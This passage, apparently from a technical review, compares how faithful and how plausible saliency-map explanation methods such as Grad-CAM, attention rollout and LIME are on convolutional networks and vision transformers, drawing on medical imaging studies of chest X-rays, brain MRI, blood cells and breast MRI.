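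Medical networks do seem to learn such shortcuts. *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification* (Wollek, Graf and colleagues, 2023) trained a transformer to detect pneumothorax, a collection of air around the lung. Doctors often drain the air through a chest tube. On some X-rays, heatmaps from two explanation methods marked the tube instead of the air, so the transformer had probably learned to use tubes as evidence. Those heatmaps may be faithful, but they would score badly against an outline of the pneumothorax.

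Doctors' ratings have the same limitation. Three radiologists judged whether heatmaps for this transformer were useful. For cases the network had detected correctly, they rated an attention-based method favourably 47 times out of 90 and Grad-CAM 46 times out of 90. Artificial heatmaps made from human outlines of the pneumothorax, which had no connection to the network's reasoning, did better, with 19 favourable ratings out of 30.

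Good accuracy doesn't guarantee plausible heatmaps either. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026), two models classified pituitary tumours in brain images with over 94% accuracy, but Grad-CAM's hottest pixel fell inside the tumour in fewer than 13% of cases. Grad-CAM may have marked the wrong places, or the models may have used evidence outside the tumour. Jia and colleagues found a similar conflict on product photographs, where the heatmaps with the best overlap had the worst deletion score.

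### The opposite result on chest X-rays

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, found that a convolutional network produced more plausible heatmaps than a vision transformer, including on X-rays from VinDr-CXR. They trained DenseNet-121 and ViT-B/16 on the same American X-rays and applied Grad-CAM to both. The two networks ranked diseased cases above healthy ones about equally well. The table shows how often the hottest point fell inside the region that radiologists had marked.

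| Test pictures | Marked findings | DenseNet-121 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 191 | 0.487 | 0.188 |
| Stanford | 827 | 0.541 | 0.368 |
| Hanoi (VinDr-CXR) | 1,243 | 0.327 | 0.224 |

For 520 of the Stanford findings, separate radiologists also marked the most representative point. Their points fell within the reference region 88.8% of the time, compared with 57.5% for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16.

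This comparison is better controlled than the one by Zhu and colleagues, because it uses the same explanation method and training data for both networks. But Grad-CAM suits DenseNet-121 much better than ViT-B/16, because only DenseNet-121 ends in the same way as ResNet-50.

Other results also suggest that Grad-CAM worked poorly on the transformer. Chapagai and colleagues measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest, dividing the share of the heatmap's total intensity inside the chest by the share of the image that the chest covers. A uniform heatmap scores 1. Typical values were 1.55 to 1.67 for DenseNet-121 and 0.98 to 1.21 for ViT-B/16.

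They also compared these values with those from LIME and SHAP, which here averages gradients between the picture and a set of other X-rays. On ViT-B/16, LIME and SHAP agreed fairly well (rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.62), but Grad-CAM's correlations with them were only 0.08 to 0.22. On DenseNet-121, Grad-CAM and SHAP agreed well and LIME was the outlier. LIME replaced hidden regions with zeros, and similar replacements gave poor LIME heatmaps on ResNet-50 in earlier experiments. These disagreements suggest that neither network should be judged by a single method, though agreement between methods wouldn't prove that any of them is faithful.

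The researchers ran one check relevant to faithfulness. When they replaced the trained final classifier with random values, the Grad-CAM heatmaps of both networks changed almost completely. A heatmap that stayed the same couldn't be explaining what the network had learned. Passing this check is necessary for faithfulness but far from sufficient, and the study includes no removal test. Chapagai and colleagues cite an earlier study of lung CT scans in which Grad-CAM was less faithful on transformers than on convolutional networks.

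They mainly asked whether an implausible heatmap can warn a doctor that a prediction is wrong. They tested whether heatmaps were more concentrated on the chest for correct detections than for false alarms, using a score on which 0.5 means chance. At the training hospital, heatmap concentration scored 0.484 for DenseNet-121 and 0.524 for ViT-B/16, while the networks' own confidence scored 0.646 and 0.660. Heatmaps for wrong detections were usually as anatomically plausible as those for correct ones. Choosing a network because its heatmaps look sensible would therefore give little protection against its errors.

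### Eleven methods on dementia scans

Martin and colleagues compared eleven explanation methods, more than the chest X-ray studies did. They fine-tuned ResNets and ViTs, both pretrained on ImageNet, to recognise Alzheimer's disease from single slices of brain MRI scans, with separate networks for horizontal (axial), front-facing (coronal) and side (sagittal) slices. They applied nine of the methods to both kinds of network, relevance propagation only to the ResNets, and attention rollout only to the transformers.

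For each network and method, they averaged the heatmaps of everyone the network classified as having Alzheimer's disease and kept the hottest 10% of the result as a mask. They then measured the overlap between the ResNet's and the transformer's masks with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. Two random masks that each covered a tenth of the slice would have a Dice coefficient of about 0.1, or somewhat more if both stayed within the brain.

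On coronal slices, the overlap between the two architectures' heatmaps reached 0.67 with LIME and 0.64 with backpropagation, which uses plain gradients. Grad-CAM's heatmaps generally overlapped little. On sagittal slices, there was little or no overlap, whichever method was used. So whether the two kinds of network seem to use the same brain regions depends on both the explanation method and the slice.

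LIME's high overlap may come partly from scoring whole superpixels. It derives these from the image, not from the network, so both networks' heatmaps have the same region boundaries. Averaging over many patients also hides differences between individual heatmaps.

Martin and colleagues treat explanation methods as "reviewers" of the evidence each network uses, and argue that agreement across methods and networks makes the marked regions more credible. But several of the methods rely on the same gradients, so they aren't independent. And if two networks use different evidence, faithful heatmaps should disagree. The researchers mention this possibility, noting that dementia affects many connected regions and that different combinations could support the same diagnosis.

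The researchers had no known correct heatmaps to compare against, and describe their comparison as "largely qualitative". Their two checks tested plausibility. The hottest regions lay mostly inside the brain, and many methods marked areas linked to Alzheimer's disease, such as the hippocampus and the ventricles. However, the patients and healthy participants weren't matched for age or sex, and ventricles differ with age. A network that partly recognised older brains could therefore produce a heatmap that looked medically correct.

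A further experiment tested whether heatmaps contain useful information about a patient. The researchers reduced each heatmap to its average value and used that number to help predict which people with mild cognitive impairment would develop dementia. Adding it to clinical data raised the area under the precision-recall curve from 62.8% to 69.4%. When the predictor also had the network's own dementia probability, adding the heatmap average raised the area only from 84.4% to 86.1%.

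These are the best results among many combinations of networks and methods, and the test group had only 56 people. Both used transformer heatmaps. But an average discards all information about location, so even a large gain wouldn't show that a heatmap marked the right parts of the brain.

### Faithfulness tests on transformers alone

Wollek and colleagues trained a transformer and a DenseNet-121, and tested the faithfulness of two explanation methods, an attention-based method and Grad-CAM. They replaced image patches with patches from an image for which the network's confidence was zero, and tracked how its confidence changed. On one of their three test sets, replacing the highest-scored patches first gave an area under the confidence curve of 0.04 for the attention-based method and 0.12 for Grad-CAM (lower is better). Replacing the lowest-scored patches first gave 0.67 and 0.37 (higher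 is better). The attention-based method also did better on the other two test sets.

They conclude that these results support using transformers for chest X-rays. But they scored Grad-CAM and the attention-based method only on the transformer, and didn't score any heatmaps from DenseNet-121. The attention-based method, which combines attention with gradients across layers, was designed for transformers. Its success shows that such a method can beat Grad-CAM on a transformer, but Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 could have done better than either.

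*Towards Evaluating Explanations of Vision Transformers for Medical Imaging* (Komorowski, Baniecki and Biecek, 2023) tested three heatmap methods on one ViT trained to recognise COVID-19 and other lung infections in X-rays. Faithfulness correlation, which compares heatmap values with the effects of removing random sets of pixels, was 0.16 for relevance propagation, 0.10 for attention rollout and 0.07 for LIME.

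Rollout's score is hard to compare with the other two because the researchers ignored the sign of its correlations. They reasoned that rollout isn't tied to a class, so a negative correlation might still be informative. But ignoring the sign gives even an unrelated heatmap a positive average. If they kept the software's default of 100 removals per picture, an unrelated heatmap would average about 0.08, close to rollout's 0.10. The study has no convolutional network, so it doesn't show whether 0.16 is high or low for this task.

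In *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, Barekatain and Glocker (2025) show how much scores can vary among transformers. They fine-tuned ViT, DeiT, Swin and DINO (a ViT pretrained on unlabeled images) on breast ultrasound images and photographs of blood cells, but did not include a convolutional network. They made heatmaps with Grad-CAM and gradient rollout, a version of rollout that weights attention by gradients and so gives a different heatmap for each class.

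| Images and method | ViT | DeiT | DINO | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM: deletion | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.27 | 0.82 |
| Blood cells, Grad-CAM: insertion | 0.44 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.52 |
| Blood cells, rollout: deletion | 0.42 | 0.52 | 0.36 | 0.60 |
| Blood cells, rollout: insertion | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM: deletion | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.65 |
| Ultrasound, Grad-CAM: insertion | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
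| Ultrasound, rollout: deletion | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Ultrasound, rollout: insertion | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.50 |

On blood cells, Grad-CAM's deletion score ranges from 0.27 to 0.82 among the four transformers, so the result of comparing a convolutional network with just one of them would depend heavily on which one was chosen. It would also depend on the heatmap method, since changing from Grad-CAM to rollout lowers ViT's deletion score from 0.60 to 0.42 but raises DeiT's from 0.38 to 0.52.

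In Barekatain and Glocker's table, rollout has a better deletion score than Grad-CAM for both ViT and Swin on both kinds of image, and a better insertion score for Swin on blood cells. This contradicts their statement that Grad-CAM consistently beats rollout on all four networks.

DINO with Grad-CAM has the best deletion and insertion scores on both datasets. Removal tolerance alone wouldn't improve both scores, so DINO's heatmaps may really be better. However, the difference can't be attributed to pretraining alone, because the networks also differ in size. The DINO model is a small ViT, the DeiT is a tiny one and the standard ViT is base-size.

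On blood cells, Grad-CAM's insertion score minus its deletion score is 0.48 for DINO, but −0.16 for ViT and −0.30 for Swin. A random heatmap would score about zero if both tests used the same fill value. If they did, Grad-CAM performed worse than random on two of the four transformers, possibly because of a problem in how it was adapted to them.

A transformer designed to explain its own predictions can also score poorly. *SAP-ViT* (2026) reports near-zero or negative insertion-minus-deletion scores on several medical datasets for IA-ViT, the transformer with an added part that imitates its main classifier. IA-ViT had previously beaten post hoc methods on small photographs and faces.

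### The fill value in breast MRI

In medical images, too, the fill value can determine whether a removal test works. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) tested several methods on a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. It removed patches in four ways, including attention masking, which is effectively the same as dropping tokens. The table shows deletion scores for three of them.

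| Order of removal | Black | Lowest brightness in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM, a Grad-CAM variant | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

When removed patches are filled with black, the three methods score almost the same as random removal, but attention masking clearly separates all three from random. The black was far darker than anything in the test scans, and filling patches with the lowest brightness in the scan worked much better.

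Someone who tested with only black patches might have concluded that no method works on this transformer. The network classified only 57% of the test scans correctly, which limits how far the ranking of methods applies to better classifiers.

Poolpol and colleagues also note that only Grad-CAM is specific to a class, which complicates comparing it with plain rollout. When they averaged Grad-CAM's heatmaps over the three classes, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, worse than plain rollout's 0.413. The averaged version also used gradients without their signs, so the lost class information may not explain the whole change. Studies that use rollout for a transformer and Grad-CAM for a convolutional network are therefore comparing heatmaps that also differ in whether they are specific to a class.

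### Scores and pictures from both kinds of network

*MaxGRNet* reports deletion and insertion scores on photographs of the back of the eye for a convolutional network, ResNet50, and two transformers, MaxViT-T and the new MaxGRNet. Both scores use blur as the fill value. The last column is the insertion score minus the deletion score.

| Network | Insertion | Deletion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
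| ResNet50 | 0.705 | 0.611 | 0.094 |
| MaxViT-T | 0.619 | 0.562 | 0.057 |
| MaxGRNet | 0.661 | 0.528 | 0.133 |

ResNet50 has the best insertion score and the worst deletion score, as expected of a network that tolerates blur well. Black patches have the opposite effect on it. ResNet50 falls between the two transformers in the difference column, but that column doesn't measure the networks on a common scale, so it is weak evidence that either kind has more faithful heatmaps.

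Other medical papers include both kinds of network but don't score their heatmaps the same way. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), on malaria diagnosis, gives insertion and deletion curves for its convolutional networks but discusses example Grad-CAM heatmaps for its ViT. It calls the convolutional heatmaps generally more diffuse, which describes their appearance, not their faithfulness.

Tian (2025), in *Trade-Off Analysis of Classical Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, trained ResNet18 and ViT-B/16 to detect brain tumours and compared their heatmaps on a few scans. So few examples can reveal an obvious shortcut, but they can't show which network's heatmaps are more faithful in general.

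*From ACR O‐RADS 2022 to Explainable Deep Learning* overlays Grad-CAM heatmaps on ovarian ultrasound images for both kinds of network, and warns that relying on the heatmaps alone can mislead radiologists. For the transformers, it uses activations and gradients from the last encoder layer. If that means the layer's output, the heatmaps may have the same problem as ViT-Tiny's blank heatmap in the wafer study.
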